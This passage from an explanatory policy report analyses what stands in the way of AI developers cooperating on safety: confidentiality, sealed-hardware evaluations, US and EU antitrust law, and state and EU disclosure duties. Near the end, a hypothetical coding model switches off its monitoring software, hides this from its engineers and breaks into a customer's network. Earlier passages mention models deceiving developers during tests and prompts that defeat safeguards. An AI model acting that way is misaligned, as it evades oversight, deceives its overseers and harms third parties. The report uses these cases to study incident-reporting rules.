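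There is little public evidence of how much information AI developers share with each other. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public.

Much evaluation work, however, reveals little of commercial value. Bucknall and colleagues, writing about rival countries, point out that testing whether a model produces false or biased content needn't expose sensitive information. They say the same of general software for running tests. The British government's institute, AISI, already gives away its testing software, Inspect, and announced in June 2026 that it was also releasing parts of the research software behind its evaluations.

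The objection holds for much of the work, and secrecy is a poor reason not to agree on a tool format or a bias test. It is less convincing for the dangers that most worry safety researchers. Bucknall and colleagues say that tests of hacking ability are particularly likely to need sensitive information, and that cooperating on evaluations is generally harder than cooperating on written protocols. Even a test of everyday misuse, such as AILuminate, can need protection. MLCommons keeps some of its questions private because models could otherwise train on them, although the questions contain no trade secrets.

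### Contracts and separate teams

A confidentiality clause gives a company a legal claim if its partner misuses what the partner learns, and a no-retention clause, like the one in the 2026 draft agreement, leaves the partner with less information to misuse. These are probably the cheapest protections to set up because they require no new technology and companies already sign similar terms with suppliers. No AI developer seems to have published what the drafting costs.

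Arrow's doubts about legal protection apply to these clauses. B's staff can't delete what they remember, and if B's next model does well on A's sabotage test, A can't easily show whether B copied the test or independently had the same idea.

A promise not to keep data can also conflict with a company's own security. In August 2026, Anthropic was keeping business customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A safety tester may send hundreds of forbidden requests, which a company looking for misuse would want to record. Anthropic would have to exempt a rival's testers from the policy, or the testers would have to leave their requests on a competitor's servers for a month. OpenAI was testing a system with early customers that would detect patterns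 of misuse without retaining their data. If it works well, it could remove much of this conflict.

Separate teams protect against the most direct kind of leak, in which the same person tests a rival's model and then trains their own company's model. The main cost is extra staff, because people who know how to get the most out of a model are useful for both jobs, and a company that separates the teams needs more of them.

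Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers have discussed similar rules for outside evaluators who work in their offices, such as having employees watch them and barring them from working for another lab at the same time. A rival's staff could not meet the second condition because they already work for another lab. Each company would have to trust the other to keep its testers separate from the rest of its staff, without being able to check.

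Access has been slow even for evaluators with no product to sell. When METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face hack, they planned to spend two days there. They needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. It is unclear how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from disorganisation. OpenAI also redacted non-public information from their report. A person who knew of earlier dealings between evaluators and labs told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. In such cases, even with a confidentiality clause, the two sides still have to decide which sentences it covers.

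### Graded access

A developer can also give different testers different levels of access. A rival might test only public models, while a government institute tests unreleased ones and a few trusted specialists examine model internals. This protects the most valuable secrets by limiting how many people see them.

American developers already work this way. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. All five companies give the government access to unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their draft agreement with each other.

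Setting up this arrangement requires a separate negotiation for each level, and the terms must be updated as models and policies change. The larger drawback is that the staff of rival developers, who know the most about advanced models, never see an unreleased one. They could still write tests for the government to run, but they would have to trust the government with their questions.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

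A more ambitious remedy is to run the test in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which keeps each side from seeing the other's material. An enclave is a protected part of a computer where data stays encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. The two sides first approve the code that will run. The developer then loads its encrypted model, and the tester loads its encrypted questions. The hardware issues a certificate proving that it is running only the approved code, and it releases only the results both sides agreed to share.

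Anthropic, the British institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024. Instead of real secrets, they used an old public model called GPT-2 and a published set of biology questions. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions.

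A pilot with real secrets followed two years later. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how Google, MLCommons, OpenMined and two other organisations tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private AILuminate questions. Google did not see the questions, and MLCommons did not see the model's weights or the code that runs it. The organisations believe they were the first to protect both a model of this class and another organisation's private test in this way.

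The technology was expensive to develop. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits nearly a decade of work and more than 400 contributors. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on such evaluations, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. Two developers using the software now would not have to pay for that development again, but they would still have to adapt it to their own systems, and there is no published figure for that cost.

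*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that users of sealed hardware must still rely on the cloud provider to guard the machines against physical attack. In the 2026 pilot, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so MLCommons was relying on the company whose model it was testing. Two rival developers would probably want a neutral host.

Model size is another obstacle. Flash Lite is a small model from 2025, while the most capable models run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy report from one chip may not give an auditor enough information about such a system, and that the extra encryption can slow a chip.

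Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to correct mistakes. OpenAI caught its grading errors in 2025 only because its researchers read the transcripts. A company that can't see the questions its model failed can't dispute a bad grade, and may not know what to fix. The two sides could agree to reveal a small sample of failures, but those questions would no longer be secret.

An enclave might ease Arrow's original problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) examines how AI systems could negotiate and disclose information inside such hardware. In principle, B's AI agent could read A's unpublished test inside the enclave, send out only a yes or no on whether it was worth buying, and then lose everything it had read. B would get an answer without acquiring the test. However, B would have to trust its agent's judgement, and A would have to be sure that nothing else got out.

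### The cryptography findings of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already worked together on handling one set of dangerous findings. On 5 December 2026 they published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said their researchers had found these separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

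Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published details of its attack on HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on, although the companies say the public faces no immediate threat.

The statement shows that two fierce competitors can agree on what to tell the public and what to withhold. It is weaker evidence that they could share secrets with each other, because they did not say they had exchanged findings, and each could report to the government without showing its work to the other. The weaknesses are also in mathematics that anyone can study, so the companies can describe them without revealing how they train their models. A flaw in an unreleased model would be much more awkward to disclose.

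Even so, reporting to the government could work for some flaws in models. If A told a government institute about a prompt that defeats the safeguards on its model, the institute could try the prompt on B's model and contact B only if it worked. A would have to reveal its weakness to B only if B's model had the same one. The institute would need access to both models and enough skilled staff to run the check quickly.

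## How does antitrust law affect the cost of cooperating?

Most joint safety work involves an agreement between competitors, and such agreements are suspect under antitrust law because they can limit competition. Reporting flaws to the government is an exception, since two developers can each file a report without agreeing on anything with each other. In the joining condition, the risk of a lawsuit or an investigation counts as legal exposure, *r*. Antitrust law also raises the negotiating cost, *c*, because lawyers have to vet agendas and keep prices and launch dates out of the discussion.

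### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a developer can decide on its own to delay its next model, but it may break the law if it delays because a rival has promised to do the same.

Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts won't consider any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se too, and that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement because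 rivals would promise each other to hold back their models.

Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their loss (treble damages) plus their legal fees. Suppose a court finds that an illegal slowdown made a service worth $1 a month less to each of its ten million subscribers. Their loss is $120 million a year, so the award is $360 million for each year of the slowdown. Any one defendant may have to pay all of it, because federal law gives a defendant no right to make the others contribute. State attorneys general can also sue when federal officials choose not to, so a friendly federal administration removes only part of the risk.

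The hardest precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code banned competitive bidding, so members could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", without assessing whether the claim was true. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition and that only Congress could decide an industry was too dangerous for it.

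Developers can still raise safety in court by arguing that a common test improves competition, because it lets customers compare models they could not compare before. The precedent bars them from arguing that the public is safer because they have stopped competing. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers would have to recommend years of litigation to find out.

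### From shared warnings to agreed slowdowns

The legal risk of safety cooperation depends mainly on how far it limits each developer's own decisions about what to sell and when.

| Cooperation | What the rivals do | Main antitrust concern | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Warn each other of flaws and attacks | Launch plans leak, or smaller rivals get no warning | Low |
| Common tests | Measure models in the same way | The test favours its authors' models | Low to moderate |
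| Common release thresholds | Promise not to release a model that fails | The promise limits output and can shut out a rival | High |
| Agreed slowdown | Train or release models later than they would have | A court may find it illegal per se | Highest |

Even sharing vulnerabilities can create antitrust risk if only some companies benefit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, and its members get access to a version of Mythos that other companies can't use. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, cites an April 2026 analysis which argued that this exclusive access could violate Section 1. A warning sent to every affected developer would be much easier to defend.

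One sentence in a contract can turn a common test into a common threshold. Two developers could run the same hacking test and each decide alone what to do about the score. But if they promise each other not to release a model that scores above 60%, they have agreed on when to withhold a product. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes companies that jointly invest in safety research while setting their own timelines from companies that agree to slow down together.

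Felstead ranks several versions of Alaga and Schuett's proposed coordinated pause by legal risk. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. The legal risk is greatest if developers sign a formal contract to pause. As a middle option, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal contract between developers, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

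Rivals will trust a pause only if it includes commitments, notices, checks and penalties, but those same features would prove in court that an agreement existed. A developer can reduce its legal exposure by making the deal vaguer, but it then has less protection against a rival that cheats. This tradeoff is worst for standards meant to stop developers from undercutting each other, because those standards need the most enforcement.

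### The missing US guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, American companies could consult joint guidelines from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could produce a close substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified for the second zone if they had researched new tests together while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) worked separately. A project that included all the leading developers would not have qualified.

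The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, at the end of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has said this "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to aicentral. The agencies opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and appear not to have issued a replacement by early December.

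Withdrawing the guidelines did not change Section 1 or the precedents, but it made the agencies' reaction harder to predict. Even before the withdrawal, the guidelines left some questions about AI unanswered. Felstead notes in a longer paper that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

In comments on the inquiry, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended protecting research collaborations with up to 25% of the market. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and preferred that courts judge each case on its facts, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. Their approach lets courts catch a cartel disguised as a collaboration, but leaves a developer less certain that an agreement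 is legal before signing it.

The attorneys general asked for clearer guidance on ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. A ban on training a model on the answers a rival's model gives during testing is a good candidate, since few companies would open their models to a competitor without one. A promise to delay a launch would be harder to justify as an ancillary restraint, because two companies can test each other's models without it.

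### The European approach

European law gives developers more written guidance. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that the restriction is indispensable and does not eliminate competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone in the market can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use it on fair terms.

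A common test method could meet those conditions, but a binding release threshold could not, because they require that every participant remain free to ignore the standard. The European safe route therefore helps make results comparable but does little to stop a careless developer from undercutting a careful one.

A separate EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements between competitors that together have no more than 25% of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed that limit in any narrow market for advanced models. That wouldn't make their agreement illegal, but they would have to assess for themselves whether it complies with competition law.

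Penalties also differ. European courts award victims their actual loss rather than triple damages, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A developer therefore faces less risk from customers' lawsuits and more from the regulator. Even with clear guidelines, the regulator may not favor cooperation. In September 2026 the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At about the same time, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

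### The waiver dispute and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. According to Holland & Knight, the proposal has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, which requires no agreement between competitors. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could continue. The last step would bring in other governments.

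Amodei acknowledged that the second step was legally difficult. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), the waiver would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. It would cover only conversations, but they would be about the riskiest kind of cooperation in the table.

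OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane also said the company needed no waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google, and cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal.

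Both companies could be right, because they may have had different conduct in mind. Under existing law, rivals can warn each other about a dangerous flaw with little risk, as airlines do with aircraft faults, but that precedent would not protect airlines that agreed to fly fewer planes.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through Amodei's essay and the supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day. They say the agreement makes subscriptions less valuable. They argue in the complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google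 made illegal deal*), which is very close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*, the complaint traces the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves. They accept that a company may slow down by its own decision, and that the companies may ask for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

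SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the suit and send its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural, and as of early December there appears to be no ruling on whether the four companies made an agreement.

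The plaintiffs may find an agreement hard to prove. Companies that watch each other and act alike don't break Section 1 unless they have agreed to do so, and Miller notes that the other executives endorsed "variations" on Amodei's idea. But such cases can proceed. On 14 November a judge in the same court allowed a suit against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for allegedly conspiring to restrict the supply of memory chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). The companies said they had acted independently. In 2022 an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against the same three.

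The memory-chip plaintiffs allege actual production cuts and point to prices that rose 171.8% in a year. The AI subscribers' case, as reported, relies much more on what executives said. But it began six days after the essay, and even a weak suit costs money to defend. Executives who expect a complaint to quote their public statements may prefer to discuss safety in private, where outsiders can't tell whether they are having a useful exchange or colluding.

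### What the remedies cost to use

A developer can ask the Department of Justice whether it currently intends to challenge a project the developer has not yet started. The Department answers in a business review letter. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the Department has recently revived this practice. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

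Applicants have to pay lawyers, disclose their plans to the government and wait, often for months. The wait could be much shorter if officials gave AI safety priority. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Even a favourable letter doesn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, and the Department can later reverse its position.

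The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers protection against private lawsuits. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to production. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, it also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss under federal and state antitrust law. The notice costs little to prepare, but the government publishes the partners' names and the project's aims.

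Joint development of safety tests could well qualify for the act's protection. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell and most agreements that restrict their other research, so it does not cover most agreements on release thresholds or slowdowns. Holland & Knight therefore describes the act as only partial protection.

In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards bodies. A body qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced, allow appeals and aim for consensus. To qualify, a closed group of three developers would therefore have to admit outsiders, which would slow its decisions. Even then, the limit on damages protects the organisation but not the participating competitors. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could owe single damages for a standard while its members faced treble damages.

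The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences without breaking antitrust law, provided they don't use the exchange to fix prices or share competitive plans. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might count as a cyber threat, but a model's tendency to deceive its users probably would not. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then renewed it only for short periods, one of which was due to end on 30 September 2026. A developer's lawyers therefore have to check that it is in force on the day the company shares anything.

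Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a similar exemption for AI. It would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal. As reported, the bill protects information sharing, which is already the least risky kind of cooperation, and would not permit an agreed slowdown.

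The bill's fate is unclear. Claims Journal reported on 15 September that it had become part of the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in the past tense, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Companies can't rely on the bill unless Congress enacts it, and until then the main burdens it creates are lobbying and waiting.

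Felstead's longer paper favours new laws modelled on the existing ones for information sharing and joint research, and clearer agency guidance. The later article adds that guidance could state when courts and agencies should judge a pause under the rule of reason. It also suggests that Congress could require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, which would avoid the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest option but also the least likely in the near term. Amodei has moved in the same direction. His second essay, on 30 November, set out five elements AI legislation should contain, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

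### How a limit on damages changes the decision

The invented firms A and B, with their API-only testing deal, can show what these remedies are worth. Before legal exposure, A gains $1 million from the deal and B gains $4 million. Suppose now that each firm has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit that costs $5 million to defend, and that the plaintiffs win one such suit in ten. Each firm then has a 1% chance of losing. If the plaintiffs' actual loss is $40 million and the losing firm has to pay for all of it, legal exposure is

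*r* = 10% × $5 million + 1% × *m* × $40 million

where *m* is 3 under treble damages and 1 under single damages.

| Invented figures, $ million | Legal exposure (*r*) | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treble damages | 1.70 | −0.70 | 2.30 |
| Single damages | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| Treble damages, with guidance that halves the chance of a suit | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.15 |
| Full exemption | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

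A refuses the deal under treble damages. It would just barely accept if damages were limited to the actual loss, or if guidance made a lawsuit half as likely. The limit on damages does not reduce the cost of defending a suit, which is more than half of A's remaining exposure. A would refuse again if it had to spend another $200,000 on lawyers to obtain either protection.

Limiting damages hardly affects whether developers join riskier agreements. Suppose a common release threshold carried a 5% chance of losing a case over a $1 billion loss. Limiting damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount, would cut expected damages from $150 million to $50 million. No developer would accept even the lower figure for a gain of a few million dollars, so the threshold would need an exemption or a legal mandate. Existing US laws help most with joint tests and information exchanges, where a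 fairly small change in legal risk could decide whether a company takes part.

### The case for keeping the friction

Consumers benefit from some of this legal exposure, because it deters companies from using safety as an excuse for collusion. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a dispute over the US electrical code, a private safety standard that many governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers had argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but a jury found that they had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded a plastic pipe manufacturer $3.8 million before the tripling that antitrust law requires.

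An AI developer could do something similar with less effort by supporting a test that its own models pass. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic has volunteered to admit outside evaluators and wants governments to require the same of its competitors. If the requirement costs every company $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue can easily pay it, while one with $40 million may have to close. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise argues that incumbents would gain at the expense of newcomers.

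These critics show that Anthropic could profit from its proposal, which is a reason to examine it carefully, but they don't show that the dangers are imaginary or that outside evaluators are useless. Antitrust law offers limited protection against the harm they describe, because companies can generally lobby the government together for rules that favour them without breaking the Sherman Act. A legal mandate would solve the developers' antitrust problem, but lawmakers would have to make sure that it didn't just protect the largest companies.

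FTC Chair Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

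In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested business review letters, and one stressed the need for prompt replies. Another thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. One opponent of an exemption argued that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate them directly. The Chamber chose the panel, so these opinions may not represent those of antitrust lawyers in general.

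One expert objected to letting the agencies balance safety against competition at all. The expert wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and that the agencies have no expertise in judging safety. If they could excuse a restraint because it made AI safer, they might later excuse others for whatever social goal was popular at the time. The expert still wanted the agencies to issue guidance, partly because they can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

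Developers have seen the drawback of that flexibility since December 2024. Guidance that the next administration can withdraw is enough for a three-month test, but it is much less useful to companies planning a standard meant to last for years. They could reduce the risk by asking for a separate letter on each project, but they would have to pay lawyers and wait for an answer every time.

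## Do disclosure rules make cooperation cheaper or dearer?

A developer that asks the Justice Department for a letter chooses to reveal its plans, but other disclosure rules are mandatory. California and the European Union already require the largest developers to reveal some of what they know about their models' dangers, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Standards bodies often require members to reveal any patents that a standard would need. Such rules can save rivals some bargaining, but they also give lawyers more to check.

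### How disclosure changes a deal

Suppose two developers want to compare how well their models resist requests for help with a cyberattack. If both have already published the tests they run and the scores that would worry them, their engineers can start from those documents, with less to negotiate and less confidential information to protect. Disclosure also makes it easier for rivals to spot broken promises, such as when a developer says it will test every model for hacking ability and then releases one without a hacking result.

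Disclosure rules also add work to cooperation. Lawyers have to check each public statement, someone has to decide what to redact, and different authorities may want the same result in different formats. Engineers may also tell a partner less if the partner's warning could trigger a report to the government, or if a plaintiff's lawyer could later obtain their emails.

Disclosure rules affect a developer's decision to cooperate by changing the costs and benefits of the deal itself. If firm A, from the earlier examples, spends $1 million a year on reports that the law requires, that money doesn't affect its decision, because A must spend it with or without a deal with B. Under the API-only deal, A's net gain was $0.5 million. Suppose that publication saves A $300,000 in negotiation and $200,000 in expected losses from leaks, but that A pays lawyers $300,000 to decide which of the test's findings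 it must report. The deal is now $200,000 cheaper. But A can already learn some of what the test would have shown from B's published results, so suppose its benefit falls by $400,000. A's net gain is then $0.3 million, and it has less reason to sign than before.

### When silence is bad news

Developers might disclose their results even if no law required it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why a seller that can prove its quality may find it hard to stay silent.

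In a simple example, developers score between 0 and 100 on a safety test, every score is equally likely, and customers pay more for safer models. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer scored 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then work out that a silent developer scored below 50, or 25 on average, and developers above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain. If it worked for AI, rivals would not need to negotiate over whether to publish joint results, because customers would take a refusal as a sign of a low score.

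The argument needs several conditions that AI developers may not meet. Publishing has to be free. If it costs a developer as much as ten points of score would earn, developers scoring below 20 stay silent. The silent developers then average 10, so one scoring exactly 20 would gain ten points by publishing, just enough to cover the cost. Customers also have to know that the developer has a result. If half of all developers never ran the test and customers can't tell which, those that scored below about 41 can stay silent and pass as untested.

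Unravelling fails completely if customers cannot verify the claims. A developer that scored 30 can then announce 90, so customers ignore every announcement of 90, including the true ones. A developer that did score 90 gains nothing by publishing, and customers can no longer infer a low score from silence. People may also be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players on the receiving end were not sceptical enough of partners who withheld information.

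A law can partly fix this by punishing false claims. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Customers would probably trust a score measured by a rival more than a claim backed by the threat of that fine.

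### The duties in four laws

The three American laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a common template, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the laws use the same definitions but set different deadlines and recipients.

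The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the RAISE Act amendment from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). For Europe, it draws on the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the European Commission's *Article 53* and the code of practice. In these laws, a framework is a developer's written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

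| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; extra duties presumed above 10^25 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| What the public sees | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, safety summaries where needed |
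| What only officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Technical documents on request; under the code, a safety report before release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | None in the Act; the code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
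| Trade secrets | Developer may redact, but must explain why | Same | Same, and may restrict what auditors copy | Officials must keep them confidential |

The EU's threshold for extra duties is a tenth of the American one. The experts who drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If that happens, many more companies will need lawyers to comply with the rules.

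The most useful American provision for rivals that want to hold each other to a standard may be the requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model above some hacking score and the developer releases one anyway, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. Rivals get an enforceable promise without signing a contract, and with little antitrust risk because each company makes its promise alone. But the promise is weak because a developer can rewrite its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a rival might learn of a lower standard only after the model is on sale.

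The state laws also leave room for joint testing. Giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could let a rival test an unreleased model without first publishing a report on it. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, the developer need not report that as an incident. This exemption does not clearly cover deception during a test designed to measure something else.

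California's whistleblower rules affect testing contracts more directly. They bar a frontier developer from signing a contract that prevents safety staff from telling officials about certain catastrophic dangers, so a confidentiality clause for cross-testing needs an exception for such reports. The exception adds a little drafting work, but the rules also mean that two companies can't lawfully agree to conceal the most serious findings.

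Illinois goes furthest on verification. Developers there must give auditors access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, a right that METR and Redwood Research lacked when they investigated the Hugging Face hack. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The auditors' fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins points out that neither California nor New York has a comparable duty. But the audit covers whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

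### One incident and five recipients

The different deadlines matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose firm B sells a coding model in all three states and in Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers confirm that the model switched off their monitoring software, hid this from them and broke into a customer's network. This happened in ordinary use and nobody was hurt, but B concludes that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. B has signed the EU code and treats the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach.

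| Who must receive B's report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| The Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| The Illinois attorney general | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| The EU's AI Office | Saturday 6 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |

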